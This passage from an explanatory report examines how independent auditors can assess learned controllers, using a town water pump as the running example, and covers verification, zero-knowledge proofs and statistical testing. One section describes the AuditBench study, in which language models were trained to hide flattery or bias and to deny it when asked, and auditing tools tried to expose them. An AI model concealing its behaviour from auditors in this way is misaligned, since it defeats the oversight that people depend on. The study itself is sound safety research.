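The last row is the only one that can cover situations nobody has tried. Suppose the policy were a single formula that computes a score from the tank level $h$, in percent, and the town's demand $d$, in cubic metres per five minutes. It switches the pump on whenever the score is above zero:

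$$s = 0.5\,(80 - h) + 0.1\,d$$

If demand always lies between 0 and 20, the score at levels of 86 percent or more is at most $0.5 \times (-6) + 0.1 \times 20 = -1$, so the policy never starts the pump at those levels. An auditor who could only send queries might try a million combinations and still be unable to conclude this. An auditor with the formula can also work out what would defeat the policy. If the gauge reads more than two points low, a tank at 86 percent reads below 84, and the pump starts at peak demand.

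A real policy network chains together thousands of such formulas, with a bend after most of them. Verification software carries upper and lower bounds through the chain, and the bounds tend to widen until they are useless. They widen even more when the software looks many steps ahead. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported that the leading verifiers of the time were ineffective for neural controllers with complex dynamics and no time limit. Its method instead builds a simpler program that imitates the network and verifies that program. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu and Zhang (2024) trained controllers with verification in mind and proved them safe for a limited number of steps, up to about ten times as many as earlier methods.

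Such proofs still depend on a model of the world. For a controller that steers by camera, *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses an image generator in place of the real perception system. A proof about the pump would assume that the valve closes when the controller signals it to close.

### Casper and O'Neil on black-box audits

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access is not enough:

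- A system has too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can miss unusual failures.
- She cannot study the system's components separately, for example a filter apart from the model behind it.
- Her choice of inputs can mislead her, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases while leaving the flaw in place.
- Explanations of decisions that rest only on inputs and outputs often get the causes wrong.
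- When she finds a failure, she learns little about how to repair it.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five in the blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024). Her examples concern systems that make decisions about people, such as patients, and not learned controllers.

On the first point, she uses all the historical data she can get instead of guessing at inputs, and that data shows how the system treated actual people. This works well for a system with a long record, but a new pump controller has none. Records from the old controller are a poor substitute, because a controller that pumps at different hours produces different tank levels the next morning.

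She accepts the second point but denies that it is a flaw, because an audit should decide whether something is going wrong and leave the people who fix it to find out where. In the pump example, though, the components can also matter to whether something is going wrong. Suppose the tank hasn't spilled in a year. The policy may never have sent a command that would overfill it, or it may have sent one every week and the float switch blocked it each time. Both systems would have the same record, but in the second, a jammed float switch could lead to a flood.

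She answers the third by saying that the underlying reasoning doesn't matter if the system *consistently* passes a battery of tests for discrimination. In a reply to a reader, she adds that every system needs constant monitoring because things change in weird ways. This approach works when each failure is small and the auditor can catch it early. But if the system fails only in a rare flood, the auditor may not see a failure until there is an accident.

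O'Neil agrees that black-box explanations are unreliable, but she considers almost all explanations of algorithms nonsense and would rather test for harm to people. She also sees a conflict of interest in paying auditors to fix problems, because it gives them a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones they can fix. Casper and colleagues want something different from an audit, since they list better debugging among the benefits of white-box access.

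The dispute is partly about terminology. O'Neil gets her data from companies or from regulators that insist on it, and an outsider who can only query a system doesn't have these records. Casper and colleagues would count deployment details as outside-the-box access, and *AI Forensics* would call an investigator with the logs grey-box. O'Neil's practice is therefore weaker evidence for strictly black-box access than her title suggests.

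O'Neil and Casper and colleagues still disagree about the question an audit should answer. O'Neil wants to know what a system does to people where it already operates. Casper and colleagues want to know what it might do in untried conditions, including deliberate attacks, and they note that access to the inside of a reinforcement learning agent helps researchers design stronger attacks on it. For low pressure in top-floor flats, O'Neil's method is better, because a year of complaints and pressure readings would reveal a harm that inspecting the network's weights would not. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. To assess the risk of a flood that happens once in ten winters, the auditor needs at least the simulator, and probably the training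 logs.

### Does seeing inside the model help in practice?

A recent experiment complicates the case for white-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden bad habits, such as flattering the user or favouring one country, and to deny them when asked. They then gave an automated investigator, itself a language model, various tools for discovering each habit. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

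With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which was black-box, raised that to 58.0 percent by having a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. White-box tools raised success on some of the easier targets from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but one lowered the overall rate to 22.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could surface useful evidence that the investigator then failed to use well.

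This is evidence against assuming that more access automatically produces better findings. It is weaker evidence about auditing a policy that controls a pump, because the habits came from fine-tuning on texts and conversations, not from reinforcement learning, and a pump policy can't be prompted to continue a sentence. The best tools also bypassed the normal chat format, which many commercial services don't let customers do, so an auditor would often need the developer's cooperation even for these black-box tests.

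### Inspection without giving the controller away

Auditors in other fields have long inspected secret material on site. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. A developer of controllers could likewise let an auditor examine the network on a computer in its own building, under a confidentiality agreement. It could also offer a remote interface that runs her analyses on the network but never lets her copy the weights. Such an interface is hard to design because some intermediate results she might request would let her reconstruct the weights. Alternatively, the developer could give her a mock version of the system on which to develop her tests freely, then run the finished tests on the real one.

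An audit has to protect the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want test environments that the developer can't watch, so that it can't prepare its next system for the same test. One way to do this is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that runs a program that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and then signs a statement of what it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) used enclaves to run safety benchmarks on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The enclaves ran on ordinary processors, so the work took about 100 times as long and cost 21.7 times as much as on graphics processors. Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested a system that uses them, so far only on small models not in commercial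 use.

Auditors and developers can also agree on a level of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The lowest might suit a minor update, and the highest a system far more capable than its predecessors. The paper treats time separately because two outside evaluators of a language model in 2025 had less than a week. Time also matters when auditing the pump, since an auditor with full access for a week in July cannot observe how the valve behaves in frost.

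Brundage and colleagues' levels describe how much confidence an audit can support. They designed the levels for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, and they say their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Estimated cost | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box tests of several versions and a little internal information, for weeks | \$300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
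| 2 | A partial view inside, samples of training logs and staff interviews, for months | \$1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | White-box access and continuous monitoring, for years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring |
| 4 | Unannounced inspections, hardware checks and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Evasion that nobody has thought of |

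In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable immediately, and recommended it for all such companies, with the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Even a first-level audit would be far too expensive for one small town. Saving €8 a night comes to about €2,900 a year, so the audit would cost nearly a century of savings. A small pump network should cost far less to examine than a large language model, but some of the work, such as reading logs and interviewing staff, doesn't shrink with the network. It would make sense to audit the product once for all 30 towns that buy it, then check the valve, the float and the limits at each site.

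The EU's AI Act gives authorities access in stages to the AI systems it classes as high-risk, whether or not they use reinforcement learning. According to the European Commission's page *Article 74*, market surveillance authorities can access documentation and, under specific conditions, source code. The Act's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows access to source code only if the code is necessary for assessing whether the system complies, and if tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

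This order may work poorly for learned controllers. A reward function is usually a few lines of code, and a simulator is a program, so a developer could argue that an authority may see both only at the last stage. The authority could reply that the Act separately requires the technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for. But a developer might try to meet that requirement with "energy savings, with a penalty for spills", which leaves out the €100 figure.

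### Proving a result without revealing the controller

Enclaves require trust in the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and lets a developer show that a stated policy produced a stated result without revealing the policy. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the three-step procedure for neural networks in general.

The developer first commits to the policy's weights by giving the auditor a short fingerprint computed from them. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but if the developer later substitutes different ones, the auditor can detect the mismatch.

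Next, the developer runs the policy on the auditor's inputs and rewrites every operation as an equation between whole numbers. It then generates a proof that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all the equations and agree with the fingerprint.

In the last step, verification, the auditor checks the proof against the fingerprint, her inputs and the claimed output. She can do this much faster than the developer generated the proof. Much of a network's work consists of adding up products of weights and inputs, and a method called sumcheck verifies a long sum without adding it up. In a toy version, the developer claims that four numbers, 1, 1, 3 and 6, add up to 11. It encodes them in a formula that gives the four numbers when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1:

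$$g(x,y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy$$

1. The developer adds up the formula over both values of $y$ and sends the result, $2 + 7x$. The auditor inserts 0 and 1 for $x$, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. She picks a random number for $x$, say 5, which gives $2 + 35 = 37$. The developer sends the formula with that value, $11 + 15y$. She inserts 0 and 1 for $y$, gets 11 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 37.
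3. She picks a random $y$, say 4, which gives 71. The developer now uses the commitment to prove the true value of $g(5,4)$, which is also 71.

If the developer had claimed 12, it could have sent $2 + 8x$ and passed the first step. But that false expression agrees with the true one only at $x = 0$. At 5 it gives 42 instead of 37, so the developer has to keep lying until the last step exposes it. Real systems draw the random numbers from an enormous range, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing, and they add steps to hide the values. Adding four numbers directly is easier than using this protocol, but the protocol needs only 20 rounds for about a million numbers.

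### What do the proofs cost?

Generating proofs is still slow for large models. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an existing system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove an answer of 64 tokens (word fragments), nearly 1,600 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds needed to produce the answer. In results collected by Xia and colleagues, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor. Proving a single step of fine-tuning took two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

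One company reports proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second, about 20 times as fast per token as the 13-billion-parameter result. That figure comes from the company's blog post, which was not peer reviewed, and the two results used different hardware and settings. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product, and it rated the technique as still requiring research and development.

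Decisions by small controllers are much easier to prove. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that, for small models that work on tables of data, proving one result takes less than a second and verifying it takes 135 to 327 milliseconds. Those models weren't learned controllers, but a pump policy that reads four numbers may be of comparable size. The pump makes 288 decisions a day, so proving all of them at one second each would take less than five minutes. Proofs at that rate could not keep up with a car that makes ten decisions a second, but its developer could store the inputs and prove disputed decisions later.

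Proving a test result takes longer than proving a single decision. To support a claim of at most one spill in 10,000 nights, the developer would simulate 2.88 million decisions. If each decision took one second to prove, the proofs would take 33 days on one machine, and the developer would also have to prove every step of the simulator.

For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how a developer can prove that a committed model reaches a claimed score on stated evaluation texts. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model, because the proof concerns only the result. For a 13-billion-parameter model reading 512 tokens, Xia and colleagues list 131 seconds to prove the operations the method covers and less than half a second to verify the proof.

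*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another system, ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to the training data and the weights and proves that the weights resulted from training. Auditors can later ask questions about the committed material. If someone extended this to training logs, the pump's developer could commit to its record of trials now and prove years later which spill penalties the record contains, but any trial it left out of the record would remain hidden.

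A valid proof also does not show that the test was good. The developer could prove that its policy caused no spills in 10,000 simulated nights, none of which had frost. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass a cryptographically certified audit on a fixed test set and still do badly on fresh data, so the test data must be independent of the model and its training. For the pump, the auditor should choose the nights herself after the developer has committed to the policy. Even then, the proof covers only the calculation. If ice jams the gauge at 70 percent while the tank fills, the developer can still truthfully prove that the policy output "on" for a reading of 70.

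### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes?

An auditor with excellent access may still soften her report if she wants to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues say outside evaluators of leading AI companies are in this position because the companies take part voluntarily, set many of the contract terms and decide who sees the next model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay to be independent of their findings, but they don't think this is enough, since the hope of future work can still influence an auditor.

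They therefore want research into other ways of paying, with progress by the end of 2026. Insurers could pay, regulators could administer a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Insurers have good reason to want accurate results because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that covers flooded cellars has little reason to pay for a study of water pressure in top-floor flats, because low pressure leads to complaints but not insurance claims. A levy would be a better way to fund studies of such harms.

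An experiment in pollution control, rather than AI, provides evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a two-year trial that instead assigned auditors to some plants at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and their measurements were spot-checked. The usual auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new arrangement reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much the random assignment contributed.

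Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of the most advanced AI. Other professions consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm specializing in AI audits could hardly stay below that, because there are so few large AI companies. Many of the experts also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also want auditing kept strictly separate from consulting, which agrees with O'Neil's view that the person who finds the faults should not also be paid to fix them.

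The developer's remaining control is over what gets published. Most outside assessments of advanced AI are done under confidential contracts, and the public rarely learns what the contracts allow the assessor to say. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, set a partial precedent when it read a developer's unredacted safety document and then said publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

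The summary should also state what the auditor could not see. Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know an audit's access and methods to interpret it properly. Brundage and colleagues want reports to list exclusions and the reasons for them, including any refusal of access. If the company gives no adequate reason for a refusal, they want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors may. If the pump's developer declined to provide its training logs, an auditor who found no problems would still have to report the refusal.

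## What can testing a closed controller prove?

Suppose the pump's developer won't let the auditor see its files, its logs or the inside of the network. She can still connect the controller to a simulated tank and run it for as many nights as her resources allow. If the tank never spills, that is some evidence that future spills will be rare, and a short calculation shows how strong the evidence is.

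### Three divided by the number of trials

Let $p$ be the unknown chance of a spill on any one night. If the nights are independent, the chance of $n$ nights without a spill is $(1-p)^n$. A bad controller could produce a clean record by luck, so the auditor looks for the value of $p$ at which such luck would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

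The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996, rounded up. The result is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no spills.

If a controller runs for 10,000 simulated nights without a spill, the test supports a limit of only three spills in 10,000 nights. A developer who claims at most one in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean nights, which would take 82 years on a real tank. A single spill during a test of $n$ nights raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the auditor would then need about 47,000 nights to support the same claim.

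Testing whether automated vehicles meet the EU's indicative figure of one death per ten million hours requires 30 million hours of driving without a death. A hundred cars running day and night would take 34 years to complete those hours.

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, made the same calculation for the United States in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the rates at which human drivers cause harm. The mileages for injuries and crashes below come from applying their formula to those rates.

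| Harm | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles without that harm needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years of continuous driving to cover the 275 million miles. Even then, the test would show only that the cars are probably no deadlier than human drivers. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

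Whoever sets the confidence level can change these numbers a lot. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

Fleets have grown since 2016, and Waymo's robotaxis were open to the public in ten American cities by early 2026. But most of that driving happens after release, so it can't help an authority that must decide beforehand.

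### What the calculation takes for granted

The trials must be independent. Suppose the simulator replays the same 100 nights of recorded weather and demand 300 times. A fixed policy with no randomness does the same thing each time, so the auditor has 100 trials, not 30,000, and the upper limit is three spills in 100 nights. If the policy keeps learning during the test, what it learns one night changes what it does the next, so the whole test counts as one trial.

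The test conditions, including the frost, must also match the conditions in which the controller is used. Retraining can undo this match. For example, if a new version of the pump controller fills the tank earlier to use a cheaper tariff, it will often encounter combinations of tank level and demand that were rare for the old version.

Finally, the policy must stay the same. Suppose 30 towns run the pump controller and the developer retrains it every six weeks. Each version accumulates 1,260 nights of use before the next one replaces it. Even if there were no spills on those nights, the record would only support an upper limit of one spill in 420 nights.

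The developer can repeat the simulated tests on every version, which takes fairly few resources. If it vouches for the retraining process instead, the same arithmetic applies, with each retraining counted as one trial. If 20 retrainings all produce good versions, the upper limit on the share of bad versions is still 14 percent.

### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its time on uneventful nights. An auditor can find failures much sooner by searching for them.

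In one method, falsification, the auditor expresses the safety requirement as a number and searches for conditions that push it below zero. If the requirement is that the tank's level never exceeds 88 percent, the number could be 88 minus the highest level of the night. On an ordinary night the tank peaks at 84, a margin of 4. The auditor makes demand drop suddenly at three in the morning, and the peak rises to 87. She then also makes the valve close 15 minutes late. The tank reaches 91 and the margin falls to −3, so she has found a counterexample without seeing the network.

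A counterexample may depend on an unlikely coincidence, so adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures. It trains an adversary, usually by reinforcement learning, to choose the disturbances at each step. The adversary earns reward for causing a failure and loses reward for improbable disturbances. Suppose a flood can happen in two ways, and the events involved are independent. The first requires frost (one night in 50), a public holiday (one in 30) and a faulty gauge (one in 1,000), which coincide on one night in 1.5 million. The second requires only a late valve (one in 20) and low demand (one in 10), which coincide on one night in 200. The adversary should learn to cause the second, and the utility should probably fix that one first.

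Another search, the cross-entropy method, works in rounds. It samples many disturbances, keeps the most dangerous ones and samples the next round near those. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extended the method to sequences of decisions. The method can still miss failures that take varied forms. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared it with a diffusion model, a type of generator best known for making images, trained to produce sensor errors that cause collisions. In one comparison, the cross-entropy method found no failures, while up to 21.34 percent of the diffusion model's samples led to a collision. The diffusion model's samples caused failures more often in all but one of the scenarios.

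An idealised case in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) helps explain how much faster a search can find failures. In this case, a failure is possible only under a condition with probability $\delta$, and then occurs with probability $\varepsilon$. In the earlier frost example, ice jams the pump's float switch on one night in 500, and the tank spills on one in ten of those nights. Ordinary testing takes an average of 5,000 nights to produce a spill, while a search that always creates the ice takes an average of ten. The proof assumes that the search's model reproduces the real system's responses exactly, which is difficult to achieve with a simulated valve.

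### Getting a rate from a rigged test

After such a search the auditor knows that the tank can flood, but she doesn't know how often it would flood in real use, because she chose the test conditions. Importance sampling corrects for that choice. As *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes it, the method weights each result by the probability of its conditions in real use divided by their probability in the test.

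In the frost example, the true spill rate is one night in 5,000. If the auditor simulates 1,000 ordinary nights, she has an 82 percent chance of seeing no spill at all. So she makes ice jam the float on half of the nights. The weights are:

$$w_{\text{ice}} = \frac{1/500}{1/2} = 0.004, \qquad w_{\text{no ice}} = \frac{499/500}{1/2} = 1.996$$

About 500 of her 1,000 nights now have ice, and about 50 of those end in a spill. Her estimate is:

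$$\frac{50 \times 0.004}{1{,}000} = 0.0002$$

That is one night in 5,000, as it should be. The margin of error is about 27 percent either way, and ordinary testing would need around 260,000 nights to reach the same margin.

Her estimate of the spill rate depends on the one-in-500 figure for ice, which she had to get from somewhere else. If ice really jams the float on one night in 100, the true spill rate is five times her estimate, and simulating more nights will not reveal the mistake.

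She may have missed another cause. Suppose the tank also spills on one in 2,000 nights without ice, when a large customer suddenly stops drawing water. Her test contains only about 500 such nights, so there is a 78 percent chance that she sees no such spill. She would then report one spill in 5,000 nights when the true rate is 3.5 times as high. If one of these spills does appear, its weight of 1.996 multiplies her estimate by eleven. The method is right on average over many audits, but most audits here would underestimate the rate.

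*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* describes designs that cover all the main groups of dangerous conditions, but someone has to identify those groups first. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore combines importance sampling with exploration. It certifies a failure probability for a set of starting conditions, such as all pump tank levels below 70 percent at midnight.

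### The 2023 demonstration with a real car

The best-known demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published by Feng, Sun and colleagues in *Nature* in 2023. The team built simulated traffic from records of human driving. Most of the simulated vehicles drove normally throughout, but at selected moments another could make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning set the probability of that move, and the team weighted the resulting crashes as in the pump example.

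Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled with this task because dangerous moments are so rare that the learner gets almost no useful feedback. The team solved this by discarding the uneventful steps, 99.3 percent of the total in one experiment, and training on the rest.

The table gives the number of test drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent. The team calculated the numbers for ordinary traffic on the tracks because 25 million laps were too many to drive.

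| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres per drive | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | About 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

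On the tracks, a real Lincoln drove with no real traffic around it and reacted to virtual vehicles. It ran Autoware, an open-source driving system that relies mostly on conventional planning software. Reinforcement learning was used to train the virtual traffic, not the car's driving policy. But the method needs no access to the internals of the car's software, so it should also work for a learned controller.

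The accelerated highway test produced about one crash in 300 drives, compared with one in six million in ordinary simulated traffic. Each crash in the accelerated test therefore counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased in the sense that the accelerated test has the same expected result as testing in their simulated ordinary traffic. This doesn't show that the simulated traffic matches real roads. The study varied mainly the other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left out weather. One variant of the training also settled on a crash rate that was too low, so a badly trained tester can make a dangerous car look safe.

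### What a passed driving test shows

Members of the same research group have since proposed using the method in independent testing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a third party give automated vehicles two black-box tests. One resembles a human driving test and checks separate skills, such as turning left across traffic. The other measures the crash rate in accelerated simulated traffic.

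*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports results for a newer version of Autoware. In simulation, the software passed the tests for 6 of 14 skills and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 percent of cases. In several of the tests it passed, it drove with extreme caution, which can itself cause rear-end crashes.

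One skill it passed was responding to a vehicle that cuts in. The testers ran 36 cases three times each, and it avoided a collision every time. If the 36 cases were random draws, the upper limit on its failure rate across cases is 8 percent. Liu and colleagues justify a stronger conclusion by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. They count fewer cases as similar to a difficult one. In their worked example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero.

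That is plausible for cut-ins, since a slightly larger gap should be easier to handle. It is less plausible for neural networks in general, because they sometimes fail on inputs very close to ones they handle well.

The crash-rate test instead decides when another vehicle should make a dangerous move by estimating the risk of a crash as if a human were driving the car under test. It therefore speeds up the discovery of failures that human drivers also have. Failures that human drivers don't have can still turn up, but perhaps no faster than in ordinary traffic. This limit matters because, in a study cited by Liu and colleagues, more than 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

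### Finding a failure, estimating a rate, proving absence

These methods answer different questions, and a test report can mislead if it uses one as evidence for another.

| Method | Finds failures? | Estimates a rate? | Proves there are none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | Slowly | Yes, after enough failures; with none, only an upper limit | No |
| Falsification and stress testing | Often quickly | No | No |
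| Importance sampling | Often quickly | Yes, if the real frequencies are right and the test covers the main causes | No |
| Selected driving scenarios | Yes, in the chosen situations | No | Only with an assumption about untested cases |
| Formal verification | Sometimes | Not usually | Yes, within a stated range and model, but it usually needs the network |

One counterexample in an accurate simulator disproves a claim that the tank never floods. A search that finds no flood proves much less. If developers search 10,000 times without finding one, they can't apply the $3/n$ limit, because they didn't draw the trials at random from real conditions. A clever search that finds no flood is still somewhat reassuring, but nobody has a general formula for how much.

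A closed controller with few possible inputs is an exception, because the auditor can try them all. Suppose the pump policy reads the level in whole percentages (101 values), the hour (24), demand in whole cubic metres from 0 to 20 (21) and one of ten electricity prices. That makes 509,040 combinations, which a computer could test quickly. If the policy has no memory and no randomness, the auditor can prove that it never switches the pump on above 86 percent. She still can't prove that the tank never floods, because that also depends on the valve and the gauge.

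### How wrong is the simulator?

Developers usually build the simulators because they need them for training. An auditor who uses the same simulator will get results affected by its errors, such as a simulated valve that closes faster than the real one. Simulating more nights makes the auditor's estimate more precise but doesn't correct those errors. Spending a day timing the real valve in January might be more useful.

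Imrie and colleagues suggest checking four properties. The simulated inputs should resemble those the controller will receive in use. The simulator should reproduce real dynamics accurately, and it should cover the whole operating domain. Training should also return to important situations often enough. They could say that their own simulator captured the delivery vehicle perfectly only because the vehicle existed only in that simulator.

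Liu and colleagues built a road traffic simulator in which each driver has a small chance of briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle. They adjusted the chances of different errors until the simulated mix of crashes resembled the real one. The simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash records.

This agreement is impressive, but the adjustment was meant to produce it, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The team had no real data for checking the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights. The comparison also concerns crashes between human drivers, so it doesn't show that the simulator predicts how people behave around an automated car that brakes unexpectedly.

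*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies three kinds of bias in existing simulations of dangerous traffic. Simulated road users may make unrealistic decisions, their vehicles may move unrealistically, and some situations may occur too often or too rarely. The paper's simulator looks up similar real crashes and uses them to guide the simulated road users.

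The gap between simulation and reality is easier to measure directly for everyday performance than for disasters. At the industrial energy plant described earlier, the learned controller had lower costs than the conventional one in simulation but higher costs over three days on the real plant. Three days were enough to compare electricity bills, but they would provide almost no evidence about an accident that happens once in ten years.

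Crash rates can also differ greatly between tests of the same family of software. Feng and colleagues' figures for the urban track work out to about 1.4 crashes per million test drives for their Autoware car. Liu and colleagues' later simulation of the same site gave about three crashes per *thousand* miles. The software version and traffic model changed between the studies, and the routes may have too, so the difference doesn't measure either simulator's error. But a buyer who sees only one of these numbers should ask how the testers produced it.

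Kalra (2017) told the US Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* that there was no proven, practical way to establish an automated vehicle's safety before widespread use. She asked for independent validation of the testing methods. Newer methods have greatly reduced the number of tests needed, but their independent validation for rare crashes is still incomplete.

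### Tuning to the test

A developer may train a controller on the test's own scenarios without intending to deceive anyone, because engineers naturally work on the failures they can see. The controller may still perform poorly in similar scenarios outside the test.

Choosing among many versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 100 pump policies, each with a true spill rate of one night in 200, and tests each for 1,000 nights. Any given policy has only a 0.7 percent chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the 100 gets one is 49 percent. If the developer submits that policy, the $3/n$ calculation gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent, although the true rate is 0.5 percent. The limit is too low even though every test result is genuine, because the calculation is valid only if the developer chose the policy before seeing the results.

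A fresh test solves most of this problem, because the chosen policy would have less than a one percent chance of passing another 1,000 nights. The hidden verification plan in Imrie and colleagues' process offers the same protection.

An auditor needs new test cases after each round of fixes, though, because her earlier ones influenced the repairs. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware sometimes stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed the problem after hearing about it. Repeating the same cases can confirm the repair, but testers need cases that didn't influence it to estimate the new crash rate.

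### Auditors inside the training process

The earlier *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) proposed involving auditors in training itself. A group of people would watch a robot and mark each stretch of its behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. If they rejected a stretch during training, they would replace the reward function with another from a prepared set. After training, they would mark complete runs of each task. The share of acceptable stretches would go into a specification sheet supplied with the robot, so buyers could see which tasks to avoid.

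This could catch harms that a reward function leaves out. In one of Bharadhwaj's examples, a robot earns its reward for putting a cup of water in the right place, even if it spills water on nearby electronics. A person watching would immediately object to the spill.

But the share of acceptable stretches gives a small mistake the same weight as a disaster. The pump policy described earlier floods the street for five hours on one night in 1,000. If auditors divided 1,000 eight-hour nights into one-hour stretches, they would reject five out of 8,000, and the sheet would show 99.94 percent acceptable. The scheme also lets the same people steer the training and grade the result, so the robot may learn what these auditors fail to notice.

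Bharadhwaj said the scheme would not be practical as described. People can't watch a robot train for days, changing the reward may disrupt learning, and somebody has to prepare a reasonable set of alternative rewards. The scheme does not seem to have become a working audit for commercial robots. Later researchers have worked separately on similar ideas, such as learning a safety score from labelled runs, which would reduce the hours people spend watching. Liu and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that road vehicles still have no systematic programme of third-party testing.

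## What can records of a deployed controller show?

Without a programme of third-party testing, the first independent examiner of a controller may see it only after its release and be unable to run it. The examiner then has only records of what the controller did, such as a shop's prices, the videos shown to a user or a crash report. These records come from real use, so errors in a simulator don't affect them. But they cover only the situations that arose and the actions the controller chose in them.

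### Two programs that learn to charge more

Pricing is the best-studied case, mainly because of *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated a market to see whether learning programs would collude. Two firms make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit, and each picks one of 15 prices in every period. The cheaper firm sells more, but some customers stay with the other firm or buy nothing. If each firm maximized its own profit in a single period, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

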